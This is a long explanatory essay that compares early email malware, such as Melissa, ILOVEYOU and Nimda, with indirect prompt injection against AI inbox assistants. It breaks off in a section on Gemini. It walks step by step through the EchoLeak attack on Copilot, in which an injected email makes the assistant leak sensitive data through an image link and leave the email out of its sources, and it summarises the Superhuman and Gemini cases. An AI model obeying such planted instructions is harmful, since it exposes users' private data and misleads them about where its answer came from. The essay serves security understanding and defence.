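# Email malware as a precedent for prompt injection against inbox assistants

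## What email programs and AI assistants do with a message

Email malware is harmful software that reaches a computer through a received message. It became common from about 1995 on, when mail programs and related office software could run small programs that arrived with the mail. Prompt injection is a newer attack on software built on a language model, in which someone writes text that the model treats as a command. This text can arrive by email when the target is an inbox assistant, a program built on a language model that reads a user's mail and can summarize, search, draft or act. Anyone who knows the user's address can send text to the assistant, just as they can send the user an attachment.

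Software makers and administrators have spent three decades changing email so that a received message can do less damage. Which of those fixes worked, and which have a counterpart for an assistant that takes its instructions in ordinary language?

### The parts of an email

*RFC 5322* (Resnick, 2008), one of the numbered documents that define internet standards, describes a message as a series of characters in two blocks, a header section followed by a body, with an empty line between them. The header section contains lines such as From, To, Date and Subject, each made up of a name, a colon and a value. Mail servers deliver the message using a separate set of data called the envelope. The From line that a reader sees is in the header section, not the envelope, and the sender's software can put any name there unless some further check takes place.

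The 1982 message format allowed only text, and could not carry even the letters of most European languages (Freed and Borenstein, 1996). *RFC 2045* describes MIME (Multipurpose Internet Mail Extensions), which lets one message hold several parts and gives each a label, the Content-Type. The receiving program uses the label to choose what will handle the part, such as its own text display, an image viewer or a spreadsheet program. Because the sender writes the label, the sender influences which software runs on the recipient's computer.

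The simplest kind of part is plain text, which the companion document on media types, Freed and Borenstein's *RFC 2046* (1996), describes as text to be displayed "as-is", without formatting commands. Much mail also has a body in HTML, the markup language of web pages, which a program must interpret to display fonts, links and pictures. A message often carries both versions of the same text, ordered from plainest to richest, and the mail program displays the last one it can handle. Nothing in the format ensures that the versions match, so a person and an assistant may read different text.

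A program must process some parts of a message before a person can view them. Freed and Borenstein expected these parts to include spreadsheets, scheduling data and "active" mail, meaning programs that travel in a message and run on the recipient's machine. Their main example of the danger was PostScript, a language for describing printed pages that is also a full programming language, with commands for deleting and renaming files. They wrote that sending a PostScript file to a printer is usually safe because a printer can do so little harm. Before showing the same file on a computer screen, they advised, a mail program should disable the file commands from outside the language, so that the document cannot turn them back on. The risk therefore depends on what interprets the file.

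An earlier edition of the MIME standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Appendix F -- Summary of the Seven Content-types*, warns that control characters, even in plain text, could exploit the "intelligent" terminals people then used to read their mail.

### From receipt to opening

A mail server receives and stores the message. The user's mail program fetches it, uses the header fields to build the list of messages, and applies any filing rules. Many programs also have a preview pane, which displays the selected message before the user opens it in its own window. Previewing a message takes the program nearly the same work as opening it, though it feels to the user like less than opening it. In both cases, the program has to parse the body, interpret the HTML and, unless a setting prevents it, fetch images from a server that the sender chose.

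In *RFC 2183*, Troost, Dorner and Moore (1997) added a label to message parts, which is "inline" if the part appears automatically with the message and "attachment" if it should appear only after "some further action of the user". That action is typically a double-click, which makes the operating system open the file with whatever program it has on record for that type. A picture is displayed this way, but if the file is itself a program, it runs. Troost and colleagues added that a mail program should not name or store a received file in such a way that it will run "without the user explicitly initiating the action". The safeguard is therefore the user's decision, which is a good safeguard only if the user can tell what the double-click will do.

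Macros and scripts made it hard to tell whether opening a file or message would run code. A macro is a small program stored inside an Office document, useful for jobs such as rebuilding a table or filling in a form letter. Word and Excel let an author tie a macro to an event, such as opening the document, so code can run while the user believes they are only reading. A script is a program written as text and run by an interpreter already on the computer. Windows 98 came with an interpreter that ran script files when the user double-clicked them. Web pages also contain scripts, and HTML mail could too if the mail program allowed it.

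Security researchers sort malware partly by how it gets around:

- A virus inserts copies of itself into other files, such as programs or documents, and travels when people pass those files on.
- A worm sends complete copies of itself from one computer to others. An email worm does this by mail.
- A trojan passes for something the user wants, and need not copy itself.

The categories overlap. ILOVEYOU, the script that flooded mail systems in May 2000, spread like a worm and, like a trojan, relied on people opening it.

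### How an assistant reads mail

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each possible next token is. The software around it builds an answer by picking one token, adding it to the end of the sequence and running the model again. Training on large amounts of text sets the model's internal numbers, and further training makes it follow requests. The context window is the longest sequence the model can take at once. The model works only from its internal numbers and the text in that window, so an assistant has to put the text of a message there to answer a question about it.

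Years of mail may not fit in the model's context window, and processing all of it for every question would be slow and expensive. Assistants therefore use retrieval, in which a search component finds stored messages that match the user's question, by keyword or by similarity of meaning, and copies them into the window. These can include messages that the user has never opened or doesn't know exist. EchoLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, depended on this.

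The assistant acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as searching the mailbox or sending a message. The model only produces tokens. When these take an agreed form, such as the name of the sending function with an address and message text, the surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the context window. The model then continues and may call another tool. The calls usually run with the user's permissions, so an assistant that searches the mailbox can find whatever the user could find.

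Before each run of the model, the software joins everything into one text: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the retrieved messages and the results of earlier tool calls. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the result as a single continuous stream of tokens. Role tags divide it up, marking one stretch as the user's words and another as a tool's output, and the developers' intention is that tool output should inform the answer but never command. If *s* stands for the developer's instructions, *u* for the user's request and *m* for the text of a received message, the model computes

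P(next token | *s*, *u*, *m*)

where *s*, *u* and *m* form one sequence, end to end. The tags are simply more tokens in it. The model has no second input, reserved for data, into which the software could put *m*.

The request and the message are joined because the model has to relate one to the other. To answer "when does she want to meet?", for example, it has to base its answer on what the message says, so the message must be able to change the answer.

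*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), an article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. SQL is a language for querying databases, and in an SQL injection an attacker types text into a web form that the database then runs as part of a query. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the database engine never interprets the user's input as an instruction. David C wrote that a language model has no such division between instructions and data, because it only ever deals with the "next token".

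Bruce Schneier's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes a similar weakness that the telephone network once had. In the 1960s a caller could make free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone, because commands to the switch travelled along the same path as voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but tricks of this kind kept working until a new signalling system, standard in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel.

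Developers train models to rank their sources of instructions. Under the instruction hierarchy, as summarized in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), the developer's instructions take precedence over the user's, and the user's over anything in a tool's output. Early models had learned to follow instructions but not which ones to ignore, which made them easy to hijack. The ranking is a learned behavior that may fail on a given text, whereas a database engine handles parameters the same way however the input is worded.

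The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) credits it to the programmer Simon Willison, who modelled it on SQL injection. The paper distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker and types something to get around the developer's rules, from indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim. In the indirect form, the attacker writes instructions into an email, a document or a web page, and the assistant brings them into its context window during ordinary work. David C gives the example of a job applicant who has no access to a recruiter's scoring system but hides a line of text in a CV, which the system then processes as an instruction to approve the application.

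An inbox is exposed mainly to indirect prompt injection, since strangers supply so much of its content. An injected instruction is text that an outsider places in content an assistant reads, worded so that the model will treat it as a command. Brodt and colleagues distinguish injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its training taught it to refuse. An injected instruction can succeed without a jailbreak if it asks for something the model would ordinarily do. For an inbox assistant, that includes a good deal, such as searching for a document and mailing it to someone.

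### Five questions to ask of any attack

The same five questions apply to a macro from 1999 and to an injected instruction from this year:

1. What does the message carry? It may be a program, a document with a program inside, an HTML body or a sentence.
2. What interprets it? Something has to turn the characters into an effect, whether Word, a script interpreter, the software that draws HTML or a language model.
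3. What triggers it? The trigger is the event that makes a received message take effect, such as a double-click, a preview or an assistant's reading. Where the user makes no decision to run the code or follow the instructions, this is automatic execution. A zero-click attack needs no click or opening by the victim, though an assistant may still need an ordinary request from its user.
4. Whose authority does it use? Usually it is the recipient's. Security engineers speak of a "confused deputy" when an attacker with few rights gets a program with more rights to act on the attacker's behalf.
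5. How does it leave or spread? Private data may go out to the attacker, which is exfiltration, or copies of the message may go on to new victims.

Suppose a colleague sends a harmless meeting request for Tuesday at ten, with a line asking everyone to have the latest budget figures to hand. In 1996, Freed and Borenstein imagined a similar case, in which a mail program would use scheduling data to conduct a dialogue with the user and might then send something back.

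First, a person opens the message, which contains a structured calendar part and a sentence. The mail program interprets the calendar part and can do only a few things with it, such as show the time, check for a clash and offer a button to accept. The person interprets the sentence. Opening the message displays it, and clicking the button creates the calendar entry and sends a short acceptance to the organizer, although some calendar programs add the meeting provisionally as soon as it arrives. The program uses the authority of the user's account only for those few operations. The budget figures are not retrieved unless the person decides to fetch them.

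Now the user leaves the same message unopened and asks an assistant what needs doing before Tuesday. The question doesn't mention the message, but it prompts the assistant to retrieve it, and the model interprets the sentence along with the calendar data. The assistant may then search the mailbox for the budget figures and draft a reply that contains them. The search uses the user's access, so it covers mail that the colleague could never open. If the user approves the draft, the figures are sent with it. If the assistant has a sending tool and may use it without asking, it sends them at once. No harm follows here, because the colleague is entitled to the figures and the user is glad of the help. If a stranger had written the same line, the assistant could have taken the same steps, unless the model or the software around it took account of who had sent the message.

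## How received email came to run code

Between 1995 and 2001, malware writers found four main ways to make a received message run code on the reader's computer. Two, macros in Office documents and script files sent as attachments, used features that worked as Microsoft designed them. The other two exploited flaws in Internet Explorer, the web browser that Microsoft's mail programs also used to display HTML messages.

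### Macros in documents

Concept, which appeared in 1995, was the first Word macro virus to spread widely. It contained a macro named AutoOpen, and Word automatically ran any macro with that name when the user opened the document. This macro copied itself and several others into the global template, Normal.dot, which Word loads every time it starts. One of the copies then took over the Save As command and put the macros into whatever the user was saving. Concept spread when people gave each other infected documents, on disks or by email, because it could not send itself.

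Macro viruses soon became common. By 1998 there were more than 1,000 variants for Word and other products, according to a count cited by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected reports of computer attacks and published advisories on them (CERT/CC, 1999).

Melissa, a Word macro virus of March 1999, also mailed itself. In its advisory, CERT/CC (1999) described what happened on a computer with Word 97 or Word 2000:

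1. The user opens the attached document. If the user allows macros, Word runs the code that Melissa's author tied to the opening of the document.
2. The code lowers Word's macro security setting, so that Word will run macros in future without a warning.
3. The code looks in the registry, where Windows keeps its settings, for a mark showing that Melissa has already mailed itself from this computer. If there is no mark, it has Outlook send the infected document to the first 50 entries in every address book the user can read. Then it writes the mark.
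4. The code copies itself into Normal.dot, so that new documents contain it too.

Melissa also inserted a joke about a word game into the document if the minute of the hour matched the day of the month.

Melissa's message had the sender's full name in the subject line, and a short text described the attachment as something the recipient had asked for. It came from the account of someone who had the recipient in an address book. If one of the 50 address book entries Melissa mailed was a mailing list, everyone on the list received a copy. Melissa needed Outlook on the computer to send mail, but the user could be reading mail in another program. On a Macintosh, it could infect documents but not send mail.

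Melissa could also leak documents. Once in Normal.dot, it infected the user's own files. If the user gave one of these to a colleague whose computer was still clean, Melissa mailed that file to the colleague's contacts. This exfiltration was accidental, since nobody was collecting the files, but a confidential document could still reach dozens of people.

CERT/CC found no sign that Melissa exploited any new vulnerability. Melissa combined two intended features. Word ran macros when a document opened, and Outlook let other programs read the address book and send mail, an ability that software companies relied on for their own products.

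The first confirmed reports of Melissa came in on a Friday, and by the following Monday it had reached more than 100,000 computers at over 300 organizations. One site received 32,000 infected messages within 45 minutes, according to CERT/CC, and some sites had to take their mail systems offline. Melissa also hit Microsoft, which limited its own email (Los Angeles Times, 1999).

ExploreZip followed in June 1999. It was an ordinary program disguised as a compressed archive, and the user had to open it for it to run. KC Lemson, who tested attachments for the Outlook team, recalled in Microsoft's *The history of attachment security in Outlook, part 1* that it was the first virus to spread by replying to messages already in the inbox. Users had learned not to open attachments from strangers, but Lemson noted that this advice was useless against ExploreZip. The attachment came in a reply, on the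 same subject, from someone the victim had emailed.

Melissa had already weakened the advice, since its messages came from acquaintances. ExploreZip's messages also came as replies, which people expect. In both cases, the recipient could tell from the sender's name whose computer had sent the message, but not whether that person had meant to send it.

### Scripts as attachments

ILOVEYOU, also known as the Love Letter worm, began to spread on May 4, 2000. It was a standalone script written in VBScript, a simple programming language from Microsoft. The attachment was named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. Windows uses the last part of a file's name to decide how to open it, and .vbs marks a script. But by default Windows hid the endings of file types it recognized, so many people saw a name ending in .TXT and took the file for plain text. The web page *Love Letter* calls the double ending important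 to the worm for this reason.

A double-click passed the file to Windows Script Host, the interpreter that runs such scripts. The script then had the user's full rights on the computer. FitzGerald (2000), in *When Love came to Town*, an analysis for the trade journal *Virus Bulletin*, went through what it did next. It copied itself into the Windows folders and changed the registry so that it would run every time the computer started. It searched the hard disk and any network drives for other scripts and replaced them with copies of itself. It also damaged other files, in ways that depended on the type:

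- It overwrote JPEG pictures with its own code, deleted them and left a script with the picture's name plus .vbs.
- It hid MP3 music files and put a script with a similar name beside each one.
- It overwrote and deleted several kinds of web and script file without leaving a replacement of the same kind.

The music files were still on the disk, though early reports often described them as deleted. FitzGerald wrote that panicked users double-clicked what looked like their lost music and ran the worm over and over. If the files were on a shared drive, colleagues could start it the same way, so the worm no longer needed email to spread once it was inside an organization.

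ILOVEYOU mailed itself to every entry in every Outlook address book, whereas Melissa stopped at 50. It also sent a separate message to each address, while Melissa sent one message per address book. FitzGerald thought this might explain why ILOVEYOU put a heavier load on mail servers. ILOVEYOU recorded the addresses it had used, so on a later run it could skip them and write to any the user had added since.

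The worm could also spread through mIRC, an online chat program, and it tried to download a second program that would email the user's passwords to an outside account. Few victims lost passwords, because the internet provider hosting the second program removed it early in the outbreak.

A week after the ILOVEYOU outbreak, FitzGerald suggested that it may have done more harm than Melissa because more computers could run it. Windows Script Host may have been on more machines in 2000 than Word 97 had been a year earlier, and most mail programs probably gave less warning about an attachment than Word gave about a macro. These guesses fit the way the software worked, since Word had been warning people about macros for some time, while a script file opened like any other attachment.

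Turning off Windows Script Host stopped the worm completely. CERT/CC (2000) explained how to do it, but cautioned that the change might also disable functions the user wanted.

### Infection counts and damage estimates

By 6 p.m. on the first day, CERT/CC had received over 400 reports of ILOVEYOU, covering more than 420,000 computers. Brock (2000) gave these figures to a US Senate subcommittee in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testifying for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By the afternoon of May 8, CERT/CC had heard from more than 650 sites with over 500,000 affected systems.

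These numbers cover only organizations that chose to report. Others surely had the worm too, so the true total was probably higher. It is also unclear whether each site counted a computer as affected when it received the message or only when it ran the script. Brock said that the Departments of Commerce and Justice received many infected messages but that few people there opened the attachment.

The damage estimates are much weaker. Brock reported early figures ranging from $100 million to over $10 billion worldwide, and told the senators that GAO had no basis for commenting on the overall loss. Nobody could reliably price lost working time, missed business or lost customer confidence, and companies were unlikely to disclose all their losses.

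Three weeks after the Melissa outbreak, Keith Rhodes testified to a House subcommittee that no data existed on the resulting losses of productivity or information (GAO, *Information Security*, 1999). When the subcommittee asked again in May, GAO's reply, also titled *Information Security* (1999), repeated the CERT/CC count of 300 organizations and 100,000 computers and added that none of this data was specific to federal agencies.

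What individual agencies told GAO about ILOVEYOU is more useful. Brock listed these among others:

- The Department of Health and Human Services received about 3 million infected messages, and parts of it had disrupted email for up to six days.
- The Department of Labor spent over 1,600 hours of its employees' time and over 1,200 hours of contractors' time on recovery.
- The Veterans Health Administration had received 7 million messages by May 10, against 750,000 during Melissa, and spent about 240 hours on recovery.
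- NASA had at least 1,000 damaged files, some of which it could not restore from backups.

The Veterans Health Administration spent less than a tenth as many hours handling a flood of mail as the Department of Labor did. Worldwide estimates more or less have to multiply a count of messages or computers by an average cost, which would miss differences this large. The hours also leave out what other employees lost while they had no email.

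Brock testified that only seven of the 20 agencies GAO contacted avoided widespread infection, and he attributed this largely to their using mail software other than Outlook. The script could still damage files on those agencies' Windows computers if someone ran it, but it could not mail itself without Outlook's address books and sending functions.

### Scripts in the message body

BubbleBoy became known in November 1999, and Kak appeared soon after. Both carried their code in the HTML body of the message, so the user had no attachment to open. Outlook 2000 and Outlook Express 5 displayed such messages using Internet Explorer, which could run scripts in them as it did on web pages.

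A script on a web page can do little by itself and normally cannot access files on the visitor's disk. However, it could call ActiveX controls, software components already installed on the computer that could do anything other programs could. To prevent misuse, Microsoft had a control's author mark it "safe for scripting" if no script could use it to do harm. Internet Explorer let scripts use marked controls without asking the user. CERT/CC pointed out that this protection depended on the quality of the author's work, so marked controls required an especially high degree of trust.

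One control, scriptlet.typelib, was wrongly marked safe for scripting. Developers used it to generate files that describe script components, so it could create and change files on the disk. Microsoft acknowledged the error in *Patch Available for "scriptlet.typelib/Eyedog" Vulnerability* (1999), after Georgi Guninski, an independent consultant, reported it. According to CERT/CC, any HTML that Internet Explorer displayed could use the control to write files with the user's permissions and without warning. This included HTML in web pages, email, newsgroup postings and server log entries.

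With this control, displaying a message was enough to run a program:

1. The user opens the message, or in Outlook Express merely selects it with the preview pane showing.
2. Internet Explorer's display software interprets the HTML and runs the script inside it.
3. The script calls scriptlet.typelib, which writes a file into the folder of programs that Windows starts automatically.
4. The next time the computer starts, Windows runs that file, now with none of the limits that apply to a script on a web page.

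BubbleBoy then mailed itself to the addresses in the user's Outlook address books. Kak set itself as the user's signature in Outlook Express, so it went out inside the messages the user wrote. Recipients saw a genuine message from someone they knew, with no attachment.

CERT/CC's *Exploitation of "Scriptlet.Typelib" ActiveX Control* (2000) recorded reports of Kak from late February 2000, and new infections were still coming in that June. CERT/CC had no direct report of anyone infected with BubbleBoy, which seems to have mattered more as a demonstration. Microsoft had published a patch on August 31, 1999, before either appeared, so Kak infected computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

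The patch removed the mark, and Internet Explorer then asked the user before loading the control. CERT/CC noted that if the user agreed, the script could still write files.

Several other controls had similar problems. The same Microsoft patch dealt with Eyedog, a diagnostic tool that had the mark by mistake and let scripts read details of the computer. A control behind the "Show Me" feature in Office 2000's help system also had the mark by mistake, and according to CERT/CC, a web page could use it to open the macro security setting. Microsoft's *Patch Available for "Active Setup Control" Vulnerability* (1999) describes a control that could help run a program disguised as a safe attachment. Microsoft could correct each of these controls once someone had found the problem, but the browser still relied on every other control's author to apply the mark correctly.

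### False labels on attachments

Another mistake in Internet Explorer involved the Content-Type label, which the sender of a message controls. According to Microsoft's *Incorrect MIME Header Can Cause IE to Execute E-mail Attachment* (2001), the browser was meant to offer to open each attachment in a suitable way, such as by displaying a picture or playing a video. Because programs are dangerous to open, it was meant to run one only if the user asked for this and then confirmed it.

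Internet Explorer used a table to decide how to handle each type of content. CERT/CC's *Automatic Execution of Embedded MIME Types* (2001) reported that the entries for a few unusual types made the browser open the content without giving the user a choice. An attacker could attach a program to an email and label it as one of these types, and Internet Explorer would launch it when the user viewed the message. CERT/CC added that, according to reports, previewing the message was enough.

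The browser had in effect used the label to decide whether to ask the user, then run the file as the program it really was. Netscape, which made a competing browser and mail program, told CERT/CC that its own software always asked before opening an attachment and kept to the label, so a program labelled as a picture would be opened as a picture and appear as garbage. The makers of Lotus Notes, Opera and a mail program called Mulberry said their products did not use Internet Explorer to display HTML mail, though Lotus still told its users to upgrade the browser. Mulberry's maker added that simply viewing a message in it was harmless, because its display software handled only text styles and could not run scripts.

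When CERT/CC first published its advisory on the Internet Explorer flaw, on April 3, 2001, it knew of no successful attacks, although demonstration code was already public. The Nimda worm appeared that September. CERT/CC (2001) described the worm's email as having two parts, marked as alternative versions of the same content. One was an empty HTML body, and the other was labeled as a sound recording but contained a program named readme.exe. On a computer with a vulnerable version of Internet Explorer, Nimda was already running by the time the user saw what looked like a blank message. Users with the patch could still start the worm by opening the attachment.

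Nimda searched files for text that looked like email addresses. The security training organization SANS listed the Windows address book and the user's inbox among its sources. Nimda mailed itself to the addresses it found and repeated the process every ten days. It also spread by attacking web servers, adding code to their pages so that visitors might download Nimda, and leaving copies of itself in shared folders. CERT/CC considered erasing the disk and reinstalling everything to be the only safe way to recover.

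Klez, a family of email worms that appeared in October 2001, exploited the same flaw and was still spreading widely in 2002. It often filled the From line with another address it had found, so people complained to a sender whose computer had never been infected. CERT/CC's *W32/BadTrans Worm* recommended the same patch against another worm. *Certain MIME types can cause Internet Explorer to execute arbitrary code* (2001), a note that CERT/CC kept revising until 2004, reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

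Later in 2001, after the table was corrected, CERT/CC was tracking a separate flaw in Internet Explorer that again allowed a message to run a file. This time a download window appeared and users could in principle press Cancel, but a small file on a fast connection might finish downloading before they did.

### Features and bugs

Lemson wrote that Microsoft redesigned Outlook's security in 2000 to stop virus authors from being able to "use Outlook in perfectly valid ways to do bad things". She explicitly excluded bugs as a separate problem. Indiana University's *What is the Microsoft Outlook E-mail Security Update?* likewise describes Melissa and ILOVEYOU as exploiting some of Outlook's features.

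A bug is a difference between what a program's developers meant it to do and what it does. Internet Explorer was meant to ask before running an attached program, but it failed to ask when the attachment had one of a few labels. Microsoft corrected the table entries for those labels. Users lost nothing they wanted, since hardly anyone could have been relying on emailed programs that started themselves. The correction worked on every message that used the false labels, whatever the attached program did.

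Melissa used features that worked as designed, so Microsoft had no bug to fix. A macro that fills in a form letter when a document opens depends on the same function as one that mails the document to 50 people. A company's program might send invoices through the same Outlook commands that ILOVEYOU used to send itself. The software had no way to detect the author's intent, and users often did not know they were running someone's code. Any fix had to restrict the feature for everyone or ask someone to decide which uses were acceptable. Microsoft added a warning about attachments in 1999, and in 2000 it blocked many types of attachment and limited how other programs could use Outlook.

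The two kinds sometimes overlapped. CERT/CC blamed the scriptlet.typelib problem on an unsafe configuration: the control worked as its developers intended but was wrongly marked "safe for scripting". After Microsoft removed the mark, users had to choose whether to allow the control, much as they did with macros in Word. Melissa abused a feature, but a bug also helped it run, because unpatched copies of Word 97 could trust the macros in a template and run them without warning. Nimda could run through the browser flaw where it was present, or through a double-click where it wasn't.

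People also used the word "vulnerability" for both kinds of problem. Rhodes told Congress that Melissa showed how easily attackers could exploit vulnerabilities in widely used commercial software, while CERT/CC had found no new vulnerability in Melissa's case. Both statements are defensible, but the first might have led a reader to wait for a patch like the one that later fixed the false labels. Whether a patch could fix prompt injection depends on which kind of problem it is. Because an assistant has to use a message's content, injection looks more like the problem with Word's macros than like a wrong entry in a table.

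The table below lists the answers to the five questions for each route. ExploreZip is grouped with the attached scripts because the user started it the same way.

| | Macros: Concept, Melissa | Attached scripts and programs: ILOVEYOU, ExploreZip | Scripts in HTML mail: BubbleBoy, Kak | False labels: Nimda, Klez |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the message carry? | A Word document with macros in it | A script or program file | An HTML body with a script in it | An HTML body and a program with a false Content-Type |
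| What interprets it? | Word | Windows Script Host for a script, Windows itself for a program | Internet Explorer's display software, which calls a control wrongly marked safe | Internet Explorer's display software, which launches the program |
| What triggers it? | Opening the document with macros allowed | A double-click on the attachment | Opening or previewing the message | Opening or previewing the message, or a double-click on the attachment |
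| Whose authority does it use? | The user's, including Outlook's access to addresses and sending | The user's, including files on network drives | The user's, through a control that can write files | The user's |
| How does it leave or spread? | Concept in shared documents; Melissa by mail to the first 50 entries in each address book, sometimes with a private document | ILOVEYOU by mail to every address book entry, and by chat and shared files; ExploreZip in replies to received mail | BubbleBoy by mail to address book entries; Kak in the signature of the user's own messages | By mail to addresses found on the computer; Nimda also through web servers and shared folders |
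| Feature or bug? | Feature | Feature | Bug: a wrong safety mark | Bug: wrong entries in a table |

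## How a received message steers an AI assistant

The email attacks of 1995 to 2001 each needed a macro, a script or a program in the message. An attack on an inbox assistant can consist of ordinary sentences, because the language model interprets them. The attacker still has to get the sentences into the model's context window, and the assistant then has to do something that benefits the attacker.

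### From the mail server to the model

Suppose a stranger sends an employee an email that contains an injected instruction but no attachment or suspicious link. Older mail filters check for malware and malformed links, so they don't flag it, according to IEEE Spectrum. The mail server then delivers the email.

The assistant's software then indexes the message to make it searchable. A common method is to cut the text into pieces and convert each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software may index text that the user never sees. Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum that some recent attack emails had completely different HTML and plain-text versions. The mail program displayed the HTML, while the plain text held the injected instruction.

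When the user asks a question, the software converts that into an embedding too and looks for pieces of text close to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a piece of text *c*, it is

similarity(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|)

The cosine similarity between the lists of numbers representing the question and a piece of text equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction, and falls as they diverge. The pieces with the highest scores go into the context window along with the question. The score depends on what a text is about, so unless the software also checks the sender, a stranger's message about the budget can score as high as one from the finance department.

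The model now has the injected instruction among the documents it is supposed to use. It may ignore the instruction, or it may follow it by calling a tool, for example to open a web page, or by writing what the attacker wants into its reply. A reply can do harm without any tool call, since the user may believe a false statement in it, and the program that displays it may fetch an image from the attacker's server.

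Heinzelmann and Port (2025) tested a mail program that adds a ChatGPT-like assistant to a Gmail account. They hid an instruction in an HTML email, and the model interpreted it even if the user did nothing with that email.

Some assistants don't wait for a question either, so the delivery of an email can be enough to trigger them. Rapp pointed out that an assistant with inbox access can act on an email the instant it arrives. Meta discusses the dangers of such a design using an imaginary "Email-Bot", a single program that reads mail from strangers, has access to private data and calls tools by itself.

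### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, devised it in January 2025.

Copilot answers questions using the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, and the company's internal sites. Outsiders cannot put questions to it, but they can email someone who does. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' own account. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public material without reproducing it. The two accounts agree on the chain:

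1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business text. It gets past a Microsoft filter meant to stop injected instructions from reaching the model.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search finds the attacker's email and puts it in the context window with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks the most sensitive detail it can find in the context window and adds it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
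4. Copilot's answer gives that address as the location of an image. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but it fails to recognize this one.
5. The program that displays the answer tries to fetch the image. It accepts images only from a list of approved sites, so the attacker has routed the address through a Microsoft Teams service that is on the list. That service passes the request on.
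6. The attacker's server logs the request, including the sensitive detail in the address.

The employee would see at most a broken image. The email also included a request that its reader not mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not name it as a source.

The attack sent data out through an image because Copilot could not send email by itself. In Aim Labs' first version, Copilot's answer contained a link that the employee had to click. The researchers then switched to an image, which the browser fetches automatically. Their first route through an approved site still required the employee to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar SharePoint site. Routing the image request through Teams removed that step.

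Anything in the context window could leak, including the earlier conversation with Copilot and the files and messages it had fetched. The attacker could not browse the mailbox at will, so what could leak depended largely on what the employee asked. A question about a confidential project would put confidential documents at risk.

Ravia called this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot is a confused deputy here, as Outlook was when Melissa used it to reach the address book.

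#### Why it counted as zero-click

The attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot something, but the question did not have to mention the attacker's email. Ravia contrasted this with earlier attacks in which the user had to direct a chatbot to the malicious page or document.

The attack depended on the search finding the email. A short message on one subject would match only a few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one covering many subjects employees might ask about. If the software splits such a message into pieces and scores each one against the question, only one piece has to rank high enough. Ravia noted that Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, so this explanation is partly a guess, but in Aim Labs' tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

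An employee who uses Copilot regularly gives the attacker many chances. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one question in 50 retrieves the email, independently of the others. The chance of at least one retrieval in *n* questions is then

1 − (1 − 0.02)^*n*

which is about 87% after 100 questions, or five a day for four working weeks. The later steps still have to work, but the attacker does not need to know when the employee will ask or what about.

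"Zero-click" therefore seems a fair label, as long as readers understand that the email did not act on arrival and could not harm an employee who never used Copilot.

#### The severity score and the fix

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10 using a standard formula, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official record. Microsoft judged that an attacker could work over a network with little difficulty, without an account and without user interaction. It rated the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity (the ability to rely on data being unaltered) as low, with no loss of service.

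The US National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw at 7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Its rating and Microsoft's both record that the attack requires no user interaction and causes a high loss of confidentiality. However, the database records no loss of integrity and treats the harm as confined to the flawed component, whereas Microsoft treats it as reaching further. The two ratings therefore differ on whether Copilot and the data it can reach are one system or two for security purposes. Ravia's idea of a scope violation fits Microsoft's choice better.

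Neither number measures how often anyone used the attack. In October 2025, another Copilot flaw that disclosed information received the same score as Microsoft's 9.3, based on the same inputs. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists that flaw as not exploited.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began work on a fix in the spring and deployed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Kak, by contrast, had spread among people who lacked a patch. Microsoft published its advisory on June 11, 2025, the day Aim Labs made the research public, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against customers.

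Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use. The only known data thefts occurred in the researchers' own tests.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), a short comment on Ravia's article, Willison wrote that he had already seen such leaks in a dozen products. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", expects them wherever a system combines private data, text from an attacker and some way to send data out.

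Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, describes another case, involving the mail program Superhuman. When the user asked its assistant to summarize recent mail, an injected instruction made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to the attacker's Google Form. The data again left through images, this time using an approved Google site instead of Teams. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly.

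### An email subject line in Gemini

In EchoLeak, the data was sent out through the assistant's reply. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) got Google's Gemini assistant to send data out by using a tool. Most of their demonstrations began with a calendar invitation that had the injected instruction in its title. In the demonstration that stole mail data, the instruction was in the subject line of an email.

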